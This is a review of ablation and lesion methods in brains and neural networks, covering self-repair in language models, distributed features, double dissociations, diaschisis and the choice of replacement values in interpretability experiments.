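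Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the name task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. The rule may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average amounts to a different dose on each prompt, so the response differs too.

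Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues examined. This does not contradict the earlier 30%, because a deletion usually shrinks the sum, while exchanging one normal value for another need not. A greater limitation is that they chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood, and tested the four large models on only one task. Their results show that much apparent backup is opposition that was already present before the removal, though some parts may really take over.

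Similar opposition appears between whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary text and found that, in five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers doubled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled more, and when they removed that output, the next layer in some cases added part of the missing pattern itself. In the open model OLMo 7B, the cancellation was absent early in training and appeared later, so the model had learned it. Neighbouring layers in GPT-2 don't show this pattern, so its backup name movers must have another origin.

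### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with size. They used six Pythia models, which had all trained on the same text in the same order, and gave them the name task. They removed heads that fetch the right name and divided the result into parts:

loss at the output = contribution removed − weaker suppression − net response of other parts − rescaling

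Suppression comes from heads that lower the logit of the right name, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. To test whether the responses mattered, Gupta and colleagues also held selected heads at their output from before the removal. The table gives the results in logits, where a negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the removal.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
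|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated for the entire loss, while the three larger ones compensated for less than half of it. One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Suppression lowers the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410-million-parameter model, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The backup heads still help at 12 billion parameters, since the loss rises from 0.58 to 0.88 when they cannot respond. But the net response of all the other heads is small, perhaps because some of them change in harmful ways.

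If the trend continues, single removals will mislead researchers less in large models than they did in GPT-2 small. The evidence comes mainly from one task and one trained model of each size, and Pythia dates from 2023. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they stored the weights of these heads at low precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. How well a small model tolerates such compression is therefore a poor predictor of how well a larger one will.

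### Existing backup, compensation and relearning

A function can survive a removal in at least three ways, which call for different tests.

In **existing backup**, another part was already doing enough of the work before the removal, and it continues unchanged. The zebrafish neurons that fire together after a touch on the head are probably an example. In a language model, an attention head in the same layer as the ablated one can provide only this kind of backup, because the ablation doesn't change its input.

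**Compensation** occurs when another part changes its output because the removal changed its input. In a language model, this happens within one forward pass (a single run from input to output), without any change to the weights. Experimenters can detect it by recording the other part before and after the removal, and can test whether it matters by holding that part fixed, as Gupta and colleagues did.

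In relearning, practice changes the brain's connections. Foerster's patient recovered the use of his arm over two years of physiotherapy, and relearning may have played a part. Running a neural network with frozen weights does not change its connections, so it could relearn only if training resumed.

In a brain, overlapping function, compensation by other regions, and relearning may all act at once. If a deficit appears immediately and fades over weeks, relearning is one possible reason. A short-acting drug such as muscimol largely rules out relearning, but other regions can still compensate. Penfield and Milner's patients show that one hippocampus can usually support memory without the other. They do not show whether both normally support memory or whether one changes its activity when the other is lost.

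### Causes that single removals miss

Backups also create a problem for the definition of a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of ablation to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment and each is enough to break it, a case philosophers call overdetermination. By Lewis's test, the break depends on neither stone, because without one, the other would still have broken the window.

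Mueller argues that interpretability research has the same problem. Single ablations systematically miss causes that have backups, so repeating the experiment on more sentences will not help. The name mover heads write most of the answer in the intact model, but removing them hardly changes the answer because other heads can replace them. An account of how the model normally works should include the name movers, but predicting the effect of an ablation also requires including the backups.

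Lewis tried to account for such causes by tracing chains of events in which each event depends on the one before. Mueller points out that the last event in such a chain may not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, one unit in a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the answer, even though removing the first leaves the answer unchanged.

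Researchers who keep only units that change the final answer can miss how a model builds its intermediate results. An earlier study of a small Pythia model found a feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) that helped continue numbered lists, but did not find what produced it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the answer, and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

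### Searching for hidden backups

Chen and colleagues sorted connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, and they identify OR gates as the reason that circuits come out incomplete. One kind of search deletes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose loss does harm. If either of two connections is enough, this search can delete the first one it tests. The other then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. The order of testing determines which connection is kept, and the resulting circuit is missing half of the gate either way. Chen and colleagues also use a search that restores connections instead of deleting them, which can find both halves.

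Gong and colleagues start instead from parts already known to be important. For each remaining head, they measure the effect of ablation in the intact model and again with the known parts removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that the second measurement can be necessary, because a completely inactive backup can have the same activity, influence on the output and single-removal score as an irrelevant unit. No score based on those measurements in the intact model can distinguish the two.

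On the name task, they calculated how often each method ranked a known backup above another head, where guessing would succeed half the time. Single ablation succeeded 60% of the time and their method 94%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, success fell to about 40%, so the method's success depended on removing the name movers in particular. The 94% is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their influence after the same removal. Stronger evidence comes from eight other models, where adding the heads the method found improved the circuits and worked better than adding the same number of random heads.

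The method needs only two tests per head, but the researcher must already know which parts to remove first. If two units back each other up and the researcher has no prior reason to suspect either, ablating each one alone won't provide a reason to start with it.

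## Functions spread over shared units

Ablating a unit that has a backup may cause no deficit. Ablating a unit that takes part in several functions can cause several deficits at once, so an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the functions are inseparable. Removing a pattern of activity that runs across many units may impair one of those functions and leave the others intact.

### Two signals in two neurons

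Suppose a network has to report two independent signals, A and B, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. If neuron 1 held A and neuron 2 held B, ablating either neuron would abolish one report and spare the other. But the network could instead store the signals like this:

neuron 1 = A + B

neuron 2 = B − A

Apart from a change of scale, this is the first arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. Later layers can still recover both A and B, because A is half the result of subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, and B is half the sum of the two neurons. The table shows what later layers recover if an experimenter sets neuron 2 to zero.

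| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 before ablation | A recovered after ablation | B recovered after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With neuron 2 ablated, the network has to guess both signals when A and B differ, so its accuracy on each falls from 100% to 75%. Ablating only neuron 1 also lowers accuracy to 75%, and ablating both neurons lowers it to 50%. The interaction is 100 − 75 − 75 + 50 = 0. Even together, the four scores would suggest only that the neurons contribute equally and independently to both reports.

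The experimenter can ablate a direction instead. Let *h* be the list of activities and *v* a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. The ablation is

new activity = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

where *h* · *v* means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The direction for A is (0.71, −0.71), since A raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2. Removing it leaves both neurons holding B, so the network reports B perfectly and has to guess A. Removing the direction for B, (0.71, 0.71), does the reverse. The two directions show a double dissociation, although neither neuron is devoted to either signal.

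### More features than neurons

A network can also store more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer recovers each feature by calculating *h* · *v*, where *v* is the feature's direction, and replacing negative results with zero. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three results are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together.

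A neuron in such a network responds to several unrelated things, and even removing a direction affects other features. If an experimenter removes the first feature's direction, the reading for either of the other two falls from 1 to 0.75 when that other feature is active alone.

### Ablating selective units in image classifiers

If networks spread functions over many units, a unit that responds to only one kind of image may not be especially important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

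selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the unit's average activity for the image class that activates it most, and *r* is its average activity for all other classes. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated units and measured the damage over all classes together. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that recognised small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though this came mostly from the early layers. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales the activity of units, made units less selective but increased the information each carried about the classes. It also made the networks more robust to ablation. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective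 units might even be harmful, but cautioned that they had not measured selectivity for features smaller than a whole class. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that the total size of a unit's weights is among the best predictors of its importance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides damage to specific ones. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Ablating more selective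 units tended to do more damage to the class most affected.

The largest of 365 losses will often be large even if the damage is random, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer. Ablating these directions did less damage to the worst-affected classes than ablating real units did. This suggests that the units in this network were not arbitrary axes through a shared space, unlike those in the example with A and B. But no class depended on a single unit alone. Ablating the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, and ablating the top ten lowered it by more than 40%.

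In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), deleting selective units impaired recognition of the related category and improved recognition of the others, which may explain why such units can look harmful on average. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cautions that the whole debate relies on removing single units, which can miss a function that several units share.

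### Three levels of separation

Two functions may be separable even if no units specialise in either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three ways a network can separate functions.

| Level | Arrangement | Example with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each function has its own neurons | A; B |
| Orthogonal | Each function has its own subspace, and a rotation lines the subspaces up with separate neurons | A + B; B − A |
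| Linear | Separating the subspaces also requires stretching or slanting the space | A + B; B |

In the last example, subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives A, and neuron 2 alone gives B. No rotation can produce both readings, because their directions are not at right angles.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their own earlier activity along with each new input. They then searched for a transformation that divides the activity of 256 units into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. The search rewards a block if a simple readout can perform its task from that block alone. To test the result, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the activity back into its original form and let the network continue. They scored the outcome with a dissociation index:

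index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue that determined which to report. Their average accuracies after separation by a linear map, with negative results counted as zero, were as follows.

| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
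| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50%, so an index above 0.37 would be hard to reach here. Sorting the neurons into groups or rotating the space gave an index near zero. The remainder mattered to both tasks, so the networks were not made up of two independent halves.

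The other main experiment used networks trained on eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that seem to need different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus neurons, whose outputs are never negative, and others had tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

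| Subspaces found by | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for groups of neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08. An experimenter who ablated neurons would therefore find almost no separation in a network where a rotation shows a clear one. The further rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is weaker evidence about how the network is organised, because the linear search started from the rotation and kept the best version it found.

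Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether their search was flexible enough to produce a separation in any network, and found that flexibility alone does not explain the result. When one task contained the other, or the two shared their main computation, the index never exceeded 0.052 in either kind of network, even at the most favourable settings. In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps that stretched the space by the same amount scored 0.0009 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010.

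### Finding information and depending on it

Saha and colleagues also divided the activity of image models into subspaces for content and style, and the activity of language models into subspaces for grammar and meaning. Their evidence for these divisions comes mainly from retrieval. They took an image, found the images nearest to it in each subspace, and counted how many shared its content or its style.

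With a linear map, the style subspace in the image model Swin-Base retrieved images of the same style 16.1 times as often as the content subspace did. The ratio was only 1.1 with groups of neurons. The content subspace was 5.3 times as good as the style subspace at retrieving images with the same content. Shuffling the labels reduced these ratios to about 1. In three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, linear maps and rotations also separated grammar from meaning much better than groups of neurons did. The method largely failed on image style in ResNets, an older family of models.

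These tests show where information is available, but not whether the model uses it there. In their own experiment on motion and colour, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well, and another for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a point. The networks depended on subspaces with more dimensions, and the separation between motion and colour was clear only when each subspace had about fifteen. As a behavioural test for image models, they suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

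### Removing a direction from a language model

In one language model, a unit seems dispensable although the feature it detects is not. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 125-million-parameter model in which units that calculate "A and B" or "A but not B" replace some of the ordinary neurons. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words, such as names. Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, a measure based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right word.

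Oskin then removed the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size, and the damage was 1.6 times as great at function words as elsewhere. For a unit that detected sentence boundaries, the figures were 228 and 4.2.

Oskin's explanation is that many units contribute to each direction, so removing the direction cancels all their contributions to it at once. This is a kind of joint removal, but it leaves the same units' other contributions in place. The ratio of 148 compares removing the direction with removing a random direction, not the single unit, and removing a random direction may do very little damage. The ratio also comes from one small model with an unusual design.

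### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Researchers often find directions with a search that optimizes for the effect they are looking for. Distributed alignment search, for example, adjusts a direction until patching it from one run into another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this approach assumes that separate variables have separate activations, which may not be true in real networks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search may find a direction that changes the output by a route the network does not normally use.

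Their simplest example is a network with three units that copies its input *x*:

unit 1 = *x*, unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = *x*

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is connected but is zero on every input. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and replaces the activity along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally with the activity from a run on the input 5. The activities change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but unit 3 still holds the old value. The output changes because the patch turns the difference in unit 1 between the two runs into activity in unit 2.

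Ablating the same direction can mislead an experimenter. If the input is 4, the ablation changes the activities from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4), and the output falls to zero. Yet completely ablating units 1 and 2, the two units the direction runs across, leaves the output at 4.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model chooses between two names. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first, once in a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream. The table shows the share of the model's margin for the right name that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

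| Patched activity | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the neuron block, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the block's output. In the residual stream, it is the part that the three name-mover heads do not read. Removing the disconnected part takes away most of the neuron-block direction's effect but leaves nearly all of the residual-stream direction's effect. The search could even find a more effective direction in the neuron block after the researchers replaced its weights with random numbers.

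Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject directions that the network uses. In the network with three units, unit 3 is the obvious right answer. But part of its direction is disconnected too, in the mathematical sense, because raising unit 3 and lowering unit 2 by a suitable amount leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 fails the test.

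Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the neuron block changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that a part that removes nearly half the margin matters because several such parts together would change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce.

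The two groups disagree most about what to call a hidden route. Makelov and colleagues accept that the network with three units can be described equally well as one in which the suspect direction carries the signal and two other routes cancel each other out. They doubt that language models contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every block of neurons. Wu and colleagues think the directions reflect how the network really represents information. Patching the whole block gives better evidence than the disputed test because it does not depend on dividing up the direction. It shows that the block as a whole does not normally pass on the order of the names, but two parts inside the block might still cancel each other out.

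Saha and colleagues' controls show that arbitrary maps do not separate tasks. They do not directly address the possibility that a fitted subspace disrupts one task selectively through a route that the intact network does not use.

### What a double dissociation requires

A difference in difficulty alone can't explain a double dissociation. The lesions must differ in at least two ways, but this doesn't mean that each ability has a separate module.

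In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut lesioned an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network had no separate parts for concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth". Lesions of the connections from spelling to meaning mostly harmed abstract words. Severe lesions of a second set of connections, which corrected errors in the meaning, mostly harmed concrete words, because these had more features of meaning and so gained more from the correction. Both sets of connections served both kinds of words, but to different degrees. Lesions of equal severity also varied in their effects, and Plaut warned against drawing conclusions from single patients.

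An invented example shows how sharing can produce this pattern. Suppose pathway 1 contributes 80 points to the score on abstract words and 40 to the score on concrete words, while pathway 2 contributes 20 and 60. Destroying half of pathway 1 lowers the abstract score by 40 points and the concrete score by 20. Destroying half of pathway 2 lowers them by 10 and 30. Each lesion mainly harms a different ability but also reduces the other. If the tests are too easy or too coarse to detect the smaller losses, the result will look like a full double dissociation.

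Saha and colleagues' index would be 0.10 here, because the smaller intended loss is 30 points and the larger unintended loss is 20. The index can therefore be positive even when two functions share all their parts. The results from the motion and colour networks are more convincing because the unintended losses were under 4 points. The opposite error occurred in the tanh networks, where ablating neurons produced no double dissociation even though the tasks were separable along other directions.

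### Shared sites in the motor cortex

The motor cortex and artificial networks provide evidence for different parts of the analogy. The cortical evidence is strongest for one unit serving several outputs, because a single site affects a combination of muscles. The bed unit in Zhou and colleagues' network similarly contributes to recognising both bedrooms and youth hostels.

The evidence from language models is strongest for one function using many units. Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads of one GPT-2 layer for the signal about the order of the names. Patching a direction within any single head never changed an answer as predicted. Patching the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time, while patching the layer's whole attention output worked about 48% of the time. The cortex also offers some support, since many places in it drive the same muscle.

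However, a muscle is an output that an experimenter can record directly, while a function such as grammar is a category that researchers choose. Brain lesions are also less selective than network ablations. A stroke destroys whole cells and muscimol silences them, so neither can remove one pattern of activity and leave the same cells' other patterns intact, as an experimenter can in a network. Saha and colleagues note that researchers have not found grammar and meaning reliably separated in the small volumes of language cortex that brain scans measure. The two might still occupy separate patterns across the same cells, but a patient's lesion would damage both.

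## Removals that disturb more than the function tested

If a part serves nearly everything the system does, removing it will cause a deficit on any test, and the experimenter may credit the part with whatever ability the test measured. A removal can also disrupt intact parts elsewhere. Distant brain regions suddenly lose their usual input, and later layers of a network may receive a value that never occurred in training.

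### Transistors that only one video game needs

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording lesioned a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and tested the processor on Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the processor failed to draw the game's first frame.

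| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

By lesion logic, the 186 transistors in the second row would wrongly count as specialised. If removing one stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the pair would even form a double dissociation. But Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors belong to circuits such as adders, which any program can use. Only one game fails when its opening instructions depend on such a circuit in a way that the other two games' do not. A fourth game might need the same transistor, so they did not expect the result to generalise.

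An experimenter who tested only Donkey Kong would have found at least 1,560 transistors that the game needs, but would not have known that other games need them too. Adding more games would probably reduce the 186 as well. Jonas and Kording would have preferred to control the program, such as by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation, so that a lesion would affect a single known computation. They point out that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation. They also accept that a mammal's brain is in many ways far more specialised than this chip, so lesions may be more informative there.

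The study disabled each transistor by leaving it stuck on, so the transistor was still part of the circuit and could send a false signal to the rest of the chip. Some of the 1,560 transistors may have stopped every game for this reason, even if not every game needed them.

### A few neurons that can wreck a language model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would ruin a language model. They added random noise to a short passage 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed. Then they set the highest-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

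perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is what a model would score if it were always choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
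|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The paper's abstract attributes a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a model with 72 billion parameters, but its results attribute that rise to Gemma-7B.

Three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters then scored zero on all seven tests, which covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other skills. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons "control core language processing functions". But the damaged Llama model produced a string of backslashes for every sample question, and a model that does this will fail any test that requires a written answer, whatever abilities it retains. One of the seven tests offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A model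 that scored zero had therefore stopped giving usable answers. This deficit is too general to tie the neurons to any particular language function, just as the 1,560 transistors could not be tied to any particular game.

The perplexities also suggest that the damage did more than remove information. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is a few hundred thousand tokens at most. The damaged Gemma-7B's perplexity was vastly higher, so its remaining parts must have been producing wrong predictions, with almost no probability on the correct tokens.

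Removals by Qin and colleagues suggest that the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B serve as backups for one another, since any one of them is almost enough to keep perplexity at its normal value of 17.9. Setting any one to zero raised perplexity to 18.5 at most, and setting any three to zero raised it to 24.9 at most, but setting all four to zero raised it to 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues instead describe the critical neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others.

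### Neurons that supply a constant

Removing neurons may damage a model because later layers depend on a constant value those neurons supply. In many language models, a few numbers in the residual stream, mostly at the first token, are far larger than the rest and barely change from one text to another. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting these numbers to zero badly damaged two Llama 2 models, but setting them to their average did almost no harm. The later layers evidently depended on the numbers being large, but not on any information about the text in their small variations.

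The constant seems to be important for attention. When a head has nothing relevant to fetch, it often directs most of its attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), researchers deleted what the first block of neurons in LLaMA3 8B adds at the first token, and the sinks disappeared from all later layers. Models can also get such a constant in other ways. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations do not form in models whose designers give the attention heads their own adjustable constants.

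Qin and colleagues leave the connection between their critical neurons and attention sinks to future research, but some of their results fit it. Most of the critical neurons are in the first or last layers, in the step that writes a neuron block's result to the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, they also multiplied the activity of the seven critical neurons by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
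|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 |

Reversing every signal from these neurons did far less damage than silencing them. If later layers depended on detailed information in those signals, the reversal should have been very harmful, so the size of the activity seems to matter more than its content. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would test this more directly. Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but the neurons could still have unusually large outputs.

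### Diaschisis

A healthy brain region can also fail because it has lost a steady input. In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis, in which a lesion temporarily impairs a distant region connected to it. Soon after a stroke, a patient may therefore have deficits that come from undamaged tissue.

Suppose a neuron in region B fires only when its total input exceeds 7. Region A supplies a constant 6, and a third region supplies a signal that varies between 0 and 4 and determines the movement. The neuron normally fires whenever this signal exceeds 1. If A suddenly falls silent, the input never exceeds 4, so the neuron never fires and the movement is lost, although A carried no information about it. If the neuron's threshold then drops from 7 to 1 over several days, it will fire at the same moments as before, without A. A's role is permissive, meaning it lets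 other regions work, while the third region's role is instructive because its activity specifies the movement.

When Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced Nif, a forebrain area in songbirds, the birds' learned courtship songs deteriorated severely. After a permanent lesion of the same area, however, song recovers by itself. They traced the difference to a second area, which receives input from Nif and controls song. Silencing Nif disturbed activity in this second area. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, the song recovered once that area had adjusted its activity. In rats, silencing the motor cortex also disrupted a learned sequence of movements that survives permanent lesions. Otchy and colleagues worked out the cause only in the birds, so the rats' deficit may have a different explanation.

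Diaschisis could also have affected the experiments on monkeys' fingers. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers injected muscimol into monkeys' motor cortex, as Schieber and Poliakov had done, while recording from the premotor cortex. Premotor activity changed in both hemispheres as soon as the movement deficits began. Some of the finger deficits that Schieber and Poliakov saw could therefore have come from altered activity in premotor neurons that the drug never reached.

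An acute deficit is evidence that the brain cannot perform the task normally just after losing the region. To claim that the region itself performs the task, an experimenter also has to rule out a disturbance elsewhere, for instance by recording from the regions that receive its output. A permanent lesion gives those regions time to return to normal activity, but it also gives other regions time to take over the task. Recovery after a permanent lesion therefore doesn't show whether the lost region had an instructive role.

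*Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions, describes a case in which one brain structure substitutes for another. In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently removing either one impairs these movements only for a while, but removing both impairs them lastingly. A monkey that recovers after losing one structure therefore relies on the other. The songbirds' recovery after a single lesion looked much the same, but it happened because the second area adjusted to the loss of its input.

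Lesions can also damage more than the experimenter intended. Lopes and colleagues warn that cutting or burning the motor cortex may destroy fibres that only pass through it to connect other regions. Some toxins, such as ibotenic acid, kill the cell bodies but spare these fibres. If a deficit appears after a cut but not after an injection of such a toxin, damage to the fibres is the more likely cause.

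### What replaces a unit's output

A network with frozen weights cannot adjust over several days as the songbirds did, so a disturbance in later layers lasts as long as the ablation. But an experimenter can choose what those layers receive in place of the missing output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several options:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with 0.
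- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with the unit's output on another, randomly chosen input.
- **Optimal ablation**, their own proposal, uses whichever fixed value does the least damage on average, which a search finds by small adjustments.

None of these replacements contains information about the current input. Li and Janson call the loss of that information "deletion" and the harm that the replacement adds "spoofing". Spoofing occurs because the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or because the replacement value conflicts with what other parts are sending.

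An invented network with two neurons shows how much the choice can matter. Neuron X outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 15 on the other half. Neuron Y independently outputs −3 or +3, equally often. The later layers calculate

answer = distance of X from 10 + Y

so X contributes either 1 or 5 to the answer. The damage is the average squared difference from the intact network's answer.

| Replacement | Value given to X | Damage without X | Value given to Y | Damage without Y |
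|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 53 | 0 | 9 |
| Resampled | 9 or 15 | 8 | −3 or +3 | 18 |
| Mean | 12 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Optimal | 13 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Zero ablation makes X seem almost six times as important as Y, but Y is more important with any of the other replacements. Zero is far outside the normal range of X, so the later layers calculate a distance of 10, twice the largest contribution X makes. The optimal value makes them calculate 3, halfway between 1 and 5, which is the best they can do without information from X. By Li and Janson's reasoning, 4 of the 53 points of damage come from deletion and the other 49 from spoofing.

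Li and Janson tested these methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, using the name task. One of the methods was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a unit's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They considered it probably the best of the older methods. The replacement fits its surroundings well, although it still contains some information about the sentence. They measured damage by how far the model's predicted probabilities moved.

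| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

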